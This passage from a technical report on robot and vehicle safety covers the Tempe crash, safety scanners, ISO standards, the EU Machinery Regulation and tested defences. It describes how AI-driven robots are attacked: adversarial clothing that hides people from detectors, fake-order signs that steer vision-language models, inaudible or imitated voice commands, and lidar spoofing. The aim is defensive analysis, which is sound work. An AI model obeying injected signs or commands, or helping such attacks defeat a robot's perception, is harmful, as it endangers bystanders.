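The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it failed to detect that she was crossing in front of the car. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

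The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was little more than 20 m away and travelling at around 40 mph. It then waited one second before responding, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless braking. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

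The crash resembles what an attack might cause. The sensors registered something in the road, but the software kept changing how it classified the object and so mispredicted its path. A pattern worn by a person could exploit the same weakness by making a detector switch between classes, even while it still registered the person. The NTSB found no sign of such a pattern in the crash.

Reports about humanoids and four-legged robots contain much less detail. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked an engineer while it was copying a person's movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* collects more than a dozen news stories about the kick. One summary attributes it to an error in measuring distance, and another to a delay between the person's movement and the robot's copy. OECD labels most of the stories an incident, but labels one only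 a hazard because that story reported no injury.

A delay would make this a different kind of failure from the Tempe crash. The robot was copying a person's movements, so it may never have been designed to check whether anyone was within reach.

Xu also told Yicai that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. Qiao's report gives no cause for either incident.

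At the same conference a year later, a humanoid reportedly lost contact with its remote controller and thrashed on the floor while staff struggled to shut it down. Pulse's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* attributes this to a technical malfunction and does not mention anyone being hit. The case shows that a robot doesn't necessarily stop when it loses its operator's signal.

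Ordinary faults are enough to explain these robot cases. There is no evidence of an attacker in any of them, though press reports alone can't rule one out.

### Why these cases give no rate

A stage demonstration can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. The audience also doesn't know how many times the attack failed in rehearsal, and the researchers are unlikely to have chosen a robot on which it didn't work.

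An attack that exploits a software flaw may be more repeatable than one that uses a printed pattern, because every robot running the faulty version could be vulnerable in any light and from any angle. An update could then reduce the attack's success rate to zero. The number of injuries also depends on how many people would try either attack, which demonstrations don't show.

The lack of reported injuries is also weak evidence of safety, partly because few of these robots work near the public. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, more than any other company. heise cites the DARKNAVY researchers' figure of over 50,000 for the G1 alone, which is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's number or with Activant Capital's figure of 37,000 for Unitree's humanoids and four-legged robots combined.

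Many of these robots are also in places where strangers have little chance to attack them. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Yicai that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumer users in 2024. But Fanatical Futurist lists entertainment, business receptions and hotels among the main uses of intelligent robots, where people do come close to them.

If nobody has tried an attack, a clean record cannot show whether one would work. Even after a few attempts, a clean record would not prove that attacks fail. If attackers made ten attempts in a year, each with a 20% chance of making a robot hit someone, there would be an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that nobody was hit. If only half of any hits became public as attacks, the chance of seeing no reports would rise to 35% (0.9¹⁰).

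Many attacks might never become public, because the operator or manufacturer usually holds the robot's logs. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second only because it had the car's data. A minor collision in a warehouse or hotel is unlikely to get that kind of investigation, and a newspaper covering it would have to rely on video and witnesses.

Even with the logs, an attack may look like an ordinary fault. Suppose a robot hits someone wearing a patterned shirt, and its log lists only the objects it detected. The person would be missing from the list, just as they would be if glare had blinded the camera. To find out whether the pattern was responsible, investigators would have to run the same version of the detection software on the original images, with and without the pattern.

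Sound can leave even less evidence. A robot that stores transcripts but no audio would keep no record of who gave a command, and witnesses could not report a command they couldn't hear. An attacker who took over the robot's software could also alter or delete the log.

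## Safety sensors and stop circuits that do not recognise people

A safety-rated laser scanner can stop a robot without identifying what is in the way. It measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction and triggers a protective stop when something enters a zone that an engineer has set. The scanner does not classify objects, so a printed pattern cannot make it misclassify a person, and a robot with a working scanner should stop for someone its cameras have missed. Scanners do have limitations, but most are unrelated to patterns.

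### How a scanner decides to stop

SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, explains the principle. The scanner sends out a pulse of light and times its return. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

d = cΔT/2,

where c is the speed of light and ΔT is the delay. A leg 3 m away returns the pulse after about 20 billionths of a second. The scanner repeats the measurement in many directions across a flat plane and compares each distance with the edge of the zone in that direction.

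A person, a hand and a fallen box all have the same effect on the sensor if they are inside its zone. Clothing can affect how much light comes back, and a very dark or mirror-like surface may return a weak pulse. But the arrangement of shapes in an attacker's computed pattern does not affect the measurement. On a low vehicle, the beam also crosses the body at leg height, well below a pattern on the chest.

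According to SICK, a safety function that uses this type of scanner can reach at most performance level d or safety integrity level 2. These are reliability grades from two machinery-safety standards, and both correspond to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The grades cover faults in the equipment, not how the scanner would respond to deliberate interference with the light that reaches it.

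### How long the zone has to be

The warehouse robot in the earlier example needs 1.575 m to stop, and its zone must be longer than that. A scanner manual on ManualsHive adds 100 mm for general measurement error. Leuze, another manufacturer, gives the same figure for one of its scanners in *Parallel approach*, and 120 mm for zones with a radius over 6.25 m.

The zone also needs an allowance for feet, because the scanner usually detects a leg above the foot, and the toes may be closer to the vehicle. If the vehicle's body is less than 120 mm above the floor, the ManualsHive manual adds up to 150 mm. With both allowances, the warehouse robot's zone is 1.825 m long. The manual adds another 350 mm if a retroreflector is close to the zone, because it can distort the measurement. The total is then about 2.2 m, and worn brakes would require more.

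These figures count only the vehicle's speed, because SICK assumes in its examples that the person recognises the danger and stands still. Someone walking backwards with a trolley might not notice the danger or stop. For fixed scanners, the ManualsHive manual uses a speed of 1.6 m/s for the approaching person, taken from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices.

The warehouse robot takes 1.8 seconds to stop, including its reaction time. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.88 m in that time, so the zone would need to be about 4.7 m long to prevent contact. With the 1.825 m zone, they would collide about 0.6 seconds after detection, while the robot was still moving at 1.2 m/s.

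A longer zone makes the robot stop more often for shelves, parked trolleys and people who are only passing. Some scanners therefore switch zones according to the vehicle's speed, measured by sensors on the wheels. At half its usual speed, the warehouse robot would need a zone of only about 0.76 m.

Engineers can also get these calculations wrong. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, studied scanners on mobile machines because experience had shown that detection zones were sometimes the wrong size. If the warehouse robot's zone were 30 cm too short for it to stop in time, it would hit a stationary person at about 0.8 m/s, whatever that person was wearing.

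### Bumpers, force limits and the stop circuit

A bumper triggers a stop only after contact, so it has to compress by at least the distance the robot travels before stopping. If the bumper compresses by 10 cm, a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 m/s² could go no faster than about 0.36 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot would travel more than a metre after the bumper had fully compressed. A bumper is therefore a reasonable main safeguard only for a slow machine.

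Robot arms that work beside people often have to allow contact. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the current standard for industrial robots includes speed and separation monitoring, which keeps the arm away from a person, and power and force limiting, which restricts how hard it can press. Neither method needs to classify the person. A force limit doesn't prevent contact, as the patched-card experiment showed, and it would offer less protection against injury if the arm were holding a blade.

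An emergency-stop circuit has to keep the robot stopped after the person lets go of the button, and resetting the button should allow a restart but not cause one.

A language model can safely be allowed to request a stop, but it should not be able to cancel one or switch off the sensors that trigger it. Otherwise, any sign or spoken command that misled the model could also disable them.

One arrangement puts the safety circuit between the robot's ordinary controller and its motors. The language model proposes a movement, the controller turns it into motor commands, and the safety circuit blocks those commands when the scanner, bumper or button triggers a stop. An attacker who took over the main computer, as in the GEEKCon demonstration, could still order the robot to walk towards someone, but the circuit would stop it at the edge of the scanner's zone. This works only if the main computer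 can't shrink that zone or change the safety program.

### What the standards require

Robot standards differ by type of machine and place of use. The table covers those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with the status of drafts as of June 2026.

| Standard | Machines covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published February 2025 |
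| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Second edition, June 2023 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal-care and other service robots | 2014 edition current, replacement in the approval phase |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial settings | Committee draft |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, from the US standards body, lists new cybersecurity requirements where they affect the robot's safety. The standard now divides robots into two classes, with less demanding control requirements for very weak ones. Part 2, which ISO (2025) published at the same time, covers the finished application, including how an integrator installs the arm and its safeguards. Part 1 does not apply where the public has access, so a robot arm serving coffee in a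 shopping centre would fall outside it.

ISO 3691-4 is the closest match for the warehouse robot. It sets performance levels for detecting people and for braking, according to *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023* states that the brakes must act when power fails and when the truck loses control of its speed or steering. They must also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, which links the two halves of the zone calculation.

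The rules are less settled for mobile robots that aren't industrial trucks. ISO has a separate working draft for those used in industry. The United States already has a series of standards, R15.08, and ANSI lists a third part, dated 2026, on the responsibilities of companies that use the robots.

ISO 13482 is the main standard for robots outside industry and medicine. ISO says the new edition covers service robots for personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it at that stage in June 2026.

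Balancing robots have no published ISO safety standard of their own. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the truck standard excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. Work on a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) by Novanta, a company in the working group. That suggests publication around mid-2028. ISO limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid greeting hotel guests.

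### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes several of these principles legal duties. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive.

Under the regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices to detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle that could create a risk. Depending on the risk assessment, it may need both. The detection requirement suits a laser scanner, which detects obstacles without recognising whether they are people.

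Under the regulation, most machines must also have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and supplements other safeguards rather than replacing them. However, this requirement doesn't apply to a mobile machine's travelling function, which falls under separate rules on braking and stopping.

Several clauses of the regulation would limit what a language model could do. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. Neither operators nor the machine may change the machine's settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must perform its safety functions itself even while it follows remote orders. A manufacturer that let a language model switch off the scanner would have trouble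 meeting these requirements, although the regulation doesn't mention language models by name.

The clause on corruption requires manufacturers to protect the software and data that a machine needs to operate safely against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software. The clause fits cases like the GEEKCon takeover, but it is a poor fit for adversarial patches because a person in a patterned shirt changes no software.

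A different clause seems more relevant to patterns that hide people. It requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation, where the circumstances and risks call for it. The clause doesn't settle whether an attack using such a pattern is reasonably foreseeable. A court or regulator could reasonably find that it is, because researchers have published these patterns since 2019. It could also decide that few people would try one in a locked warehouse.

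The regulation would also help investigators. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and manufacturers must keep that data for a year. But its only purpose is to show a national authority that the machine complies, so an injured person may not be able to get it directly.

Many of the machines in the earlier experiments fall outside these rules because the regulation excludes most road vehicles, machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, and machines for military or police purposes. It does cover most commercial warehouse robots.

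### Where the protection ends

A flat scan can miss parts of the body above or below it. Someone might lean over a low barrier with their legs outside the zone and their head in the robot's path, or raise a foot above the beam while climbing a ladder. A scanner that can detect objects 70 mm wide can detect legs. On a fixed machine, Leuze's formula gives a minimum height of 300 mm above the floor for such a scanner's plane. SICK accepts a lower plane on a vehicle because the scanner moves with the vehicle. Both arrangements need a second sensor to protect a hand at chest height.

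Robots sometimes have to ignore an object that would normally stop them, such as a pallet they need to pick up. Engineers may then mute part of the sensor's protective zone, which briefly suspends its protective function, or switch to a smaller zone. The muted part does not protect a person who steps into it. The Machinery Regulation allows work with a protective device disabled only in a restricted operating mode, where hazardous movements continue only while a person holds a control, or with other measures that create a safe working area.

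Scanners are harder to use outdoors because rain, snow and dust also reflect light. If a scanner treats them as obstacles, the robot will stop needlessly, but filtering them out may slow the scanner's response or make it miss a real object. Uneven ground can also tilt the scan plane towards the sky or the road.

Some products have no safety-rated scanner. A robot that relies on an ordinary camera and a planner may avoid people well in normal use, but it has no independent sensor to detect them when the camera fails. An ordinary navigation lidar doesn't solve this by itself, because the planner may discard or misinterpret the lidar's measurements.

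Legged robots need power to stay upright, so cutting the motors to protect a person could drop the robot onto them. ISO's draft standard defines the machines it covers as those that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. If a rigid pole 1.6 m tall toppled from upright, its top would hit the floor at about 6.9 m/s, more than four times the warehouse robot's speed. A real robot would probably fall differently because its joints would bend, but a heavy one could still injure somebody.

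A safer stop might bring the robot to a standstill, lower it into a stable crouch and only then cut the power. The motors, balance sensors and control software would have to keep working during the stop, so more equipment would need a safety rating. An attacker who had taken over the balance software might also interfere with the crouch. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act quickly without creating new risks, and it exempts machines on which one would not reduce the risk. Manufacturers have to work out how a robot that falls when its power is cut can meet that requirement.

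### False lidar data and combined sensors

An attacker can't fool a laser sensor with a class label, but may be able to interfere with the light it measures. Xing and colleagues classify this as sensor spoofing, which manipulates a sensor's signal or surroundings instead of exploiting a trained model. They describe attacks that feed false data into lidar, cameras or GPS and cause robots to collide or lose their way.

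If an attacker added a false reflection inside a safety scanner's zone, the robot would stop needlessly. To make the robot hit someone, the attacker has to remove the person's real reflection or make it appear to come from further away, and keep doing so as the robot approaches. That requires equipment aimed at the sensor, unlike an attack that uses a printed shirt.

Combining cameras with lidar doesn't guarantee that the system will follow the sensor that is correct, as simulated drives by Sahu and colleagues showed. A model trained to combine the two can still make a bad decision even when it has accurate distances.

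The rule for combining sensors matters as much as their number. Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each miss a person 10% of the time, independently. If any one of them can stop the robot, the robot misses the person only when all three sensors do, which is 0.1% of the time. If at least two have to agree, it misses the person 2.8% of the time. But requiring two to agree also cuts needless stops from about 3% to 0.03% if each sensor raises a false alarm 1% of the time. When a safety scanner detects something, it normally stops the robot even if the other sensors detect nothing.

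The attack experiments described so far include no reported test of a safety-rated scanner, so the argument that a printed pattern wouldn't fool one is based on how the device works. That argument is strong for ordinary ink on ordinary cloth, and an engineer could check it by moving patterned, very dark and reflective fabrics towards a scanner and recording where each one triggers a stop. It gives much less assurance against someone who interferes with the light directly.

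### Safety cameras that learn to recognise people

Manufacturers have good reasons to want a camera in the safety circuit. A scanner covers only a thin slice of the scene and stops for a cardboard box just as it does for a child. A camera could detect a raised arm or somebody about to step out, and could let the robot continue past harmless objects. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, lists a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

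According to DGUV, ISO 13855 gives no specific instructions for placing the three-dimensional detection zones that such cameras use. In DGUV's example, with a sensor mounted above a robot, the zone had to stop short of the floor so that the sensor would not detect the floor as an obstacle. This leaves a gap at ankle height, where a low laser scanner works best.

A learned person detector also brings back a weakness that the scanner avoids, because a pattern that lowers the detector's person score can interfere with the safety function. If the camera can cancel a stop by classifying the object in the zone as a box, a successful pattern could remove the scanner's protection. That protection stays intact if the camera can only add stops.

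To show with 95% confidence that such a camera meets the usual level of reliability, less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of representative operation without a single dangerous failure. One robot running continuously would take more than 340 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about four months. Even then, the manufacturer would know little about how the camera would respond to a deliberate attack, because a pattern that works on one robot could work every time on every robot with the same software.

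The Machinery Regulation puts safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in a group with its own assessment procedures. Grounds for adding a category to this group include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risk. But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's debatable whether the term covers a detector that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes, since it doesn't change in use. Such a detector might instead belong with ordinary devices that detect people, which are in a different group.

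In July 2026, the European Union decided that most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI would not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the delay a two-year limbo and warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave out AI-supported braking. EUROGIP notes that the general safety requirements still apply in the meantime and that manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. The general requirements would cover a camera that stops a robot, but until the Commission acts, the Machinery Regulation will contain no detailed rules on how to show that the camera's learned detector is reliable.

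## Defences and how well they have been tested

A defence may block every published pattern and still fail against a new one computed to get past it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. The most informative tests give the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that defences for image classifiers usually work against particular attacks and that none stops every attack. The same seems to be true of defences for person detectors.

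### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, the software computes a change to the image that increases the detector's error, then adjusts the detector's parameters to reduce that error. Training therefore looks for the parameters θ that minimise

E[max L(f(x + δ; θ), y)].

Here x is an image, y is its correct boxes, f is the detector and L is the detector's error. The maximum is over every change δ that the training allows, and E is the average over images. The trained detector runs as fast as before because the training changes only its parameters.

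The result depends heavily on which changes the training includes. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined small patches on the objects with a very faint change across the whole image. A detector trained only on the patches did slightly worse against a patch attack than an ordinary detector, and it detected almost nobody wearing patterned clothing.

The table gives average precision for detecting people, in per cent, when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The second row gives results for the best earlier form of adversarial training, which used only faint changes across the image.

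| Faster R-CNN detector | No attack | Patch | Repeating clothing pattern | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT greatly improves detection under attack and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point, but an attacker could still hide many people. The benefit also varies with the detector's design. A transformer detector trained the same way reached only 16.8% against the repeating clothing pattern.

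These results come from digital images. Li and colleagues argue that such tests are sufficient because printing usually weakens an attack. They also ran the detector on four videos of people wearing real patterned clothing, and it detected the people in most frames. However, the clothes came from two earlier studies, so the videos don't test printed clothes designed specifically to defeat PBCAT.

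### Finding and masking patches

Another approach is to use a separate program to find suspicious regions of the image and blank them out before the image reaches the detector. Some of these programs look for unusually sharp changes between pixels, while others use a network trained on examples of patches.

In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) trained a masking network while leaving the detector, YOLOv3, unchanged. Under the strongest attack in their main test, mean average precision was 46.8% with the mask and 26.1% without it. On clean images, the mask lowered precision only from 52.3% to 52.0%. The attacker knew both networks. The system could process more than 30 images a second on a smaller collection of photographs of people.

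*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine defences of this general kind across 11 detectors. When the detectors were attacked, their average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence and about 76% with each of the best three, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, during which the warehouse robot in the earlier example would travel 45 m.

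More worryingly, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches in tests with printed patches and erased them from the image, causing the failure it was meant to prevent. A robot could avoid this by treating every suspected patch as an obstacle, but it might then stop for posters and patterned boxes.

An attacker who knew about the defence could get past several of these programs. For example, a smoother pattern can evade a program that looks for sharp changes between pixels. PAD and DIFFender, which uses a randomised image generator, were harder to defeat. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of calculating how to change a pattern to get past them, but a better search method might overcome that difficulty.

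Retraining the defences on a wider range of patches also gave mixed results. Against a pattern not in the new training images, one defence's average precision rose from 4% to 71%, but another's rose only from 18% to 22%.

### Printed clothes against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most demanding physical test. The researchers printed patterned shirts and trousers, filmed two people turning in circles in them, and ran the frames through Faster R-CNN with each of nine defences. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, for each of three sets of clothes. They designed the last set to fool three versions of the detector at once: the ordinary one, the adversarially trained one, and one that limits unusually strong internal signals.

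| Defence | Clothes for the ordinary detector | Clothes for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 77% | 65% |
| IDBD, which masks irregular areas | 25% | 51% | 70% |
| Jedi, which masks and repaints irregular areas | 79% | 84% | 88% |
| SAC or NAPGuard, trained to find patches | 96% | 68% | 96% |

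With adversarial training, the detector's miss rate was 5%, but it rose to 77% when the attacker took the defence into account. With SAC or NAPGuard, the detector had exactly the same miss rate as it did undefended for every set of clothes, so these two defences probably left the patterns untouched. The third set of clothes defeated all nine defences in at least 65% of frames, although the researchers had used only two of the defences to compute its patterns.

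Patch size is part of the explanation. In a digital test, the defence that limits internal signals helped against a patch of the usual size, but the benefit disappeared when the patch was one and a half times as wide and the attacker knew of the defence.

The test was small, probably about 128 frames for each set of clothes, since all the reported miss rates are multiples of 1/128. The researchers also counted poorly fitting boxes as misses. They report no physical results for clothes with a random pattern. But the adversarially trained detector found people in 95% of frames when they wore clothes made for a different version of the detector, so busy clothing alone can't explain its later failure.

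This experiment also weakens the argument that digital tests are enough. Jedi ranked first of the nine defences against the third pattern in rendered images but fifth against the real clothes. The experiment used the older kind of adversarially trained detector, so it doesn't show how PBCAT would perform.

### Comparing frames and comparing models

A robot can also check whether successive frames are consistent. If a person vanishes from the middle of the view and nothing there could be hiding them, the software could assume that detection has failed and slow the robot. An ordinary tracker, by contrast, eventually drops the person.

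A rule that slows the robot when its detector loses sight of a person can also slow it needlessly. Suppose a detector misses a plainly visible person in 2% of frames, with each miss independent of the others. At 30 frames a second, a rule that reacted to a single miss would slow the robot about every 1.7 seconds. Waiting for six misses in a row would avoid nearly all of these false alarms, but the robot would react 0.2 seconds later.

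An attacker who knows about frame comparison could use a pattern that works from the moment the wearer comes into view, so that nobody seems to vanish. The attack that shifted boxes sideways in Jia, Lu and colleagues' experiment would also leave a track that looks continuous. Frame comparison should help more when a pattern works only from some angles. Most of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested worked best when the camera saw the wearer from the side, so someone who turned might be detected briefly.

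Another check is to run two models and brake if either one finds a person. The printed-clothes results allow a rough estimate of how well this would work, assuming both detectors processed the same frames. With clothes made to fool the ordinary detector, a robot that also ran the adversarially trained one would miss the wearer in at most 5.5% of frames. With clothes made to fool three versions of the detector, both models would miss the wearer in at least 60.9% of frames (96.1 + 64.8 − 100). A second model is therefore very useful against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but much less useful once the attacker designs the clothes to fool it too.

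Using a different kind of sensor doesn't fully solve this, because some clothing has defeated paired visible and thermal detectors. A robot that brakes when either model detects a person will also brake for false alarms from either one.

### A proof that an object cannot vanish

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes one for object detectors. The robot doesn't need to know where an adversarial patch is, but the proof holds only if there is a single patch.

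The software first runs an ordinary detector on the whole image. It then divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blanking out a different side each time, which gives 120 partly masked views. If a line doesn't touch the patch, one of that line's two views excludes the patch completely.

Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels wide, a person occupies columns 400 to 600, and a full-height patch covers columns 480 to 520. One of the vertical lines is at column 528. Blanking out everything to its left removes the patch and leaves 36% of the person visible. If the detector recognises a person from that strip, the attacker can't affect the detection, because the masked image contains none of the patch.

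The software must then combine the results without letting the attacker delete that box. It discards a box from a masked view only if more than 60% of the first box's area lies inside a box with the same label from the whole image. It merges the remaining boxes into larger ones and reports them. An attacker could create a false box to get the strip's box discarded, but the false box would have to be labelled as a person and cover most of the strip, so the robot would still register a person there.

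The proof gives a minimum overlap between the reported box and the person's true box. If B is the area of the masked-view box, O is the part of it outside the true box, and G is the area of the true box, the reported box covers more than

(0.6B − O)/G

of the true box. In the example, if the detector's box fits the strip exactly, this is 0.6 × 0.36, or about 22%. To certify an object, the researchers repeat the check for every permitted patch position. A single position without a suitable box means the object is not certified.

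In the main results, the patch is a square that fills 1% of the image, and an object is certified if the proof guarantees that the detector finds at least part of it. The table shows results for two detectors on each of two collections of ordinary photographs, VOC and COCO.

| Images and detector | Clean average precision, before and after | Certified, patch on the object | Certified, patch far away |
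|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3%, then 92.9% | 18.0% | 58.9% |
| VOC, Swin | 93.9%, then 92.6% | 22.5% | 68.0% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3%, then 69.3% | 15.5% | 41.5% |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6%, then 68.9% | 11.7% | 34.9% |

These shares are minimums, because an attacker may still fail to hide an uncertified object. Even without an attack, the detectors in these tests were set to find only 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects. The figures also cover many kinds of object, so the share for people close to a robot could differ.

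The method needs 121 detector runs per image. Xiang and colleagues processed 25 images a second on VOC with eight graphics processors and other optimisations, but that much hardware would burden a small battery-powered robot.

In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker scored about 70% average precision against one patch attack, while NutNet scored 86% to 87%. The higher score doesn't make NutNet safer, because it applies only to that attack, whereas ObjectSeeker's certificate covers every attack within the certificate's limits.

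### Whether patterned clothing falls within the proof

The published certificates do not cover a person in a full patterned outfit. Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover the whole object, and their main results are for patches that fill 1% of the image. With the camera in the earlier example, an outfit with a visible area of 0.75 m² would fill more than 1% of the image when closer than about 9 m. An A4 sheet would do so when closer than about 2.6 m.

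In principle, the method could certify detection of a person whose patterned outfit leaves the head bare. It could remove everything below a horizontal line at the neck, but the detector would then have to recognise a person from the head alone. This probably wouldn't work often, because the share of objects certified fell as the patches on them grew. Splitting the pattern into separate patches also makes certification harder. In a test of 200 images with two patches, each filling 0.5% of the image, the method certified only 5.1% of objects when the patches could be on them.

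The proof is more useful when the pattern is on a wall poster or on the clothes of a person some distance from the bystander. When the patch was away from the object, the certified share barely changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image.

Certification also requires the object's true box, which a working robot doesn't have, so the robot can run the defence but can't check whether the proof covers the person in front of it. *MRCert* (2026) claims to present the first masking method that can certify recovery after deployment, for images that already contain a patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies a simpler task, naming the kinds of object in an image, with a certified average precision of 42% to 45%. Its output doesn't include locations, so a robot could use it to detect that a person was in view but not whether they were in its path.

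### Defences against written signs

A text filter removes writing from the image before a vision-language model receives it. This would block malicious signs but also genuine directions, such as the sign in Chang and colleagues' example that leads a car around a roadblock. A more selective filter could remove only text that looks like an order. In the sorting experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, fake official orders worked well and ordinary-looking labels never did, so such a filter might catch many of the notes that worked. It would have trouble with false warnings because they look like the notices a robot should obey. An attacker could also search for wording that passes the filter, much as the CHAI researchers searched for wording that influenced their target.

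Developers could instead train the model to treat scene text as information about its surroundings and take instructions only from its operator. The model should then check a sign saying "clear to proceed" against the camera image. Qwen followed far fewer of the sorting notes than GPT-4o and Gemini did, but the experiment didn't show whether training was the reason. This approach lets the model use helpful signs but doesn't guarantee that it will reject false ones. It could also make the model less responsive to real warnings, so developers would need to test it with both true and false signs.

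A collision check that the planner can't cancel protects a person in the robot's path better than a filter or extra training does, because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets a sign. A sign could still send the robot to the wrong place, and an unreliable distance sensor would cause missed or needless stops.

### Defences against injected speech

Speaker verification compares a voice with stored recordings before the robot accepts a command. The phone experiments by Liu, Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker can imitate the owner's vocal features, so a test needs to include imitated voices as well as strangers' voices, and it should allow repeated attempts. If a system wrongly accepts 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries. Locking the microphone after a few failures would reduce this risk, but the lock must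 not block a spoken "stop" command.

Inaudible commands can leave a trace in the recording, because the microphone adds the distortion ½v² to the speech signal v. If v contains tones at 200 and 230 Hz, the distortion includes a tone at 30 Hz, which is below the normal range of a voice. Software could look for such low tones, though rumble from the robot's motors might hide them or cause false alarms. The trace is also weaker in quieter commands. A second microphone that records ultrasound could detect the source more directly, but it wouldn't detect commands sent by a laser or an ordinary loudspeaker.

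A separate command channel avoids the need to judge whether a voice is genuine. If a robot started moving only after a command from a paired handset, an injected voice could not set it in motion, provided that the handset's link was secure. The radio flaws in Unitree's robots show that such a link may not be secure.

The audio experiments described earlier mostly measured attacks, and they don't give error rates for these defences on a moving robot.

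### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would drive a complete robot, with its usual tracker, planner and brakes, at normal speed towards a dummy. The robot would first have to stop reliably for the dummy in plain clothes. The experimenters would then compare plain clothes, a random print and a computed pattern, in random order.

The attackers should be a separate team that knows the detector, its defences and the tracker's settings. They should compute their patterns after the manufacturer has fixed the design. They should also use several patterns, because even many runs with one pattern are weak evidence about how another will perform. Tests of signs would need blank and truthful signs for comparison. Tests of speech should include real requests to stop, given at random moments while the robot is moving.

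Tests should keep the robot's normal safety functions on, because switching off its laser scanner would exaggerate the danger the complete robot poses to people nearby. They should also log which system triggered each stop. If the scanner halts the robot while the planner is still commanding it to move forward, the dummy is safe but the camera system has failed, and a test that recorded only contact would miss that failure.

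The test must also count needless stops on routes with nobody in the way, because a robot could avoid all contact by never moving. For each approach, the experimenters should record any contact, the speed at contact and the distance left after a stop. If the robot made no contact in 300 independent approaches, they could say with 95% confidence that the true contact rate under those conditions was below about 1%. They would need about 75 approaches with each kind of clothing to distinguish reliably between failure rates of 5% and 20%.

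Among the 2026 studies described earlier, *AD²* comes closest to a benchmark of this kind, because it recorded both pedestrian collisions and unfinished routes in a closed loop. However, it was a simulation, did not include wearable patterns, and did not test whether a safety-rated sensor would have stopped the vehicle.
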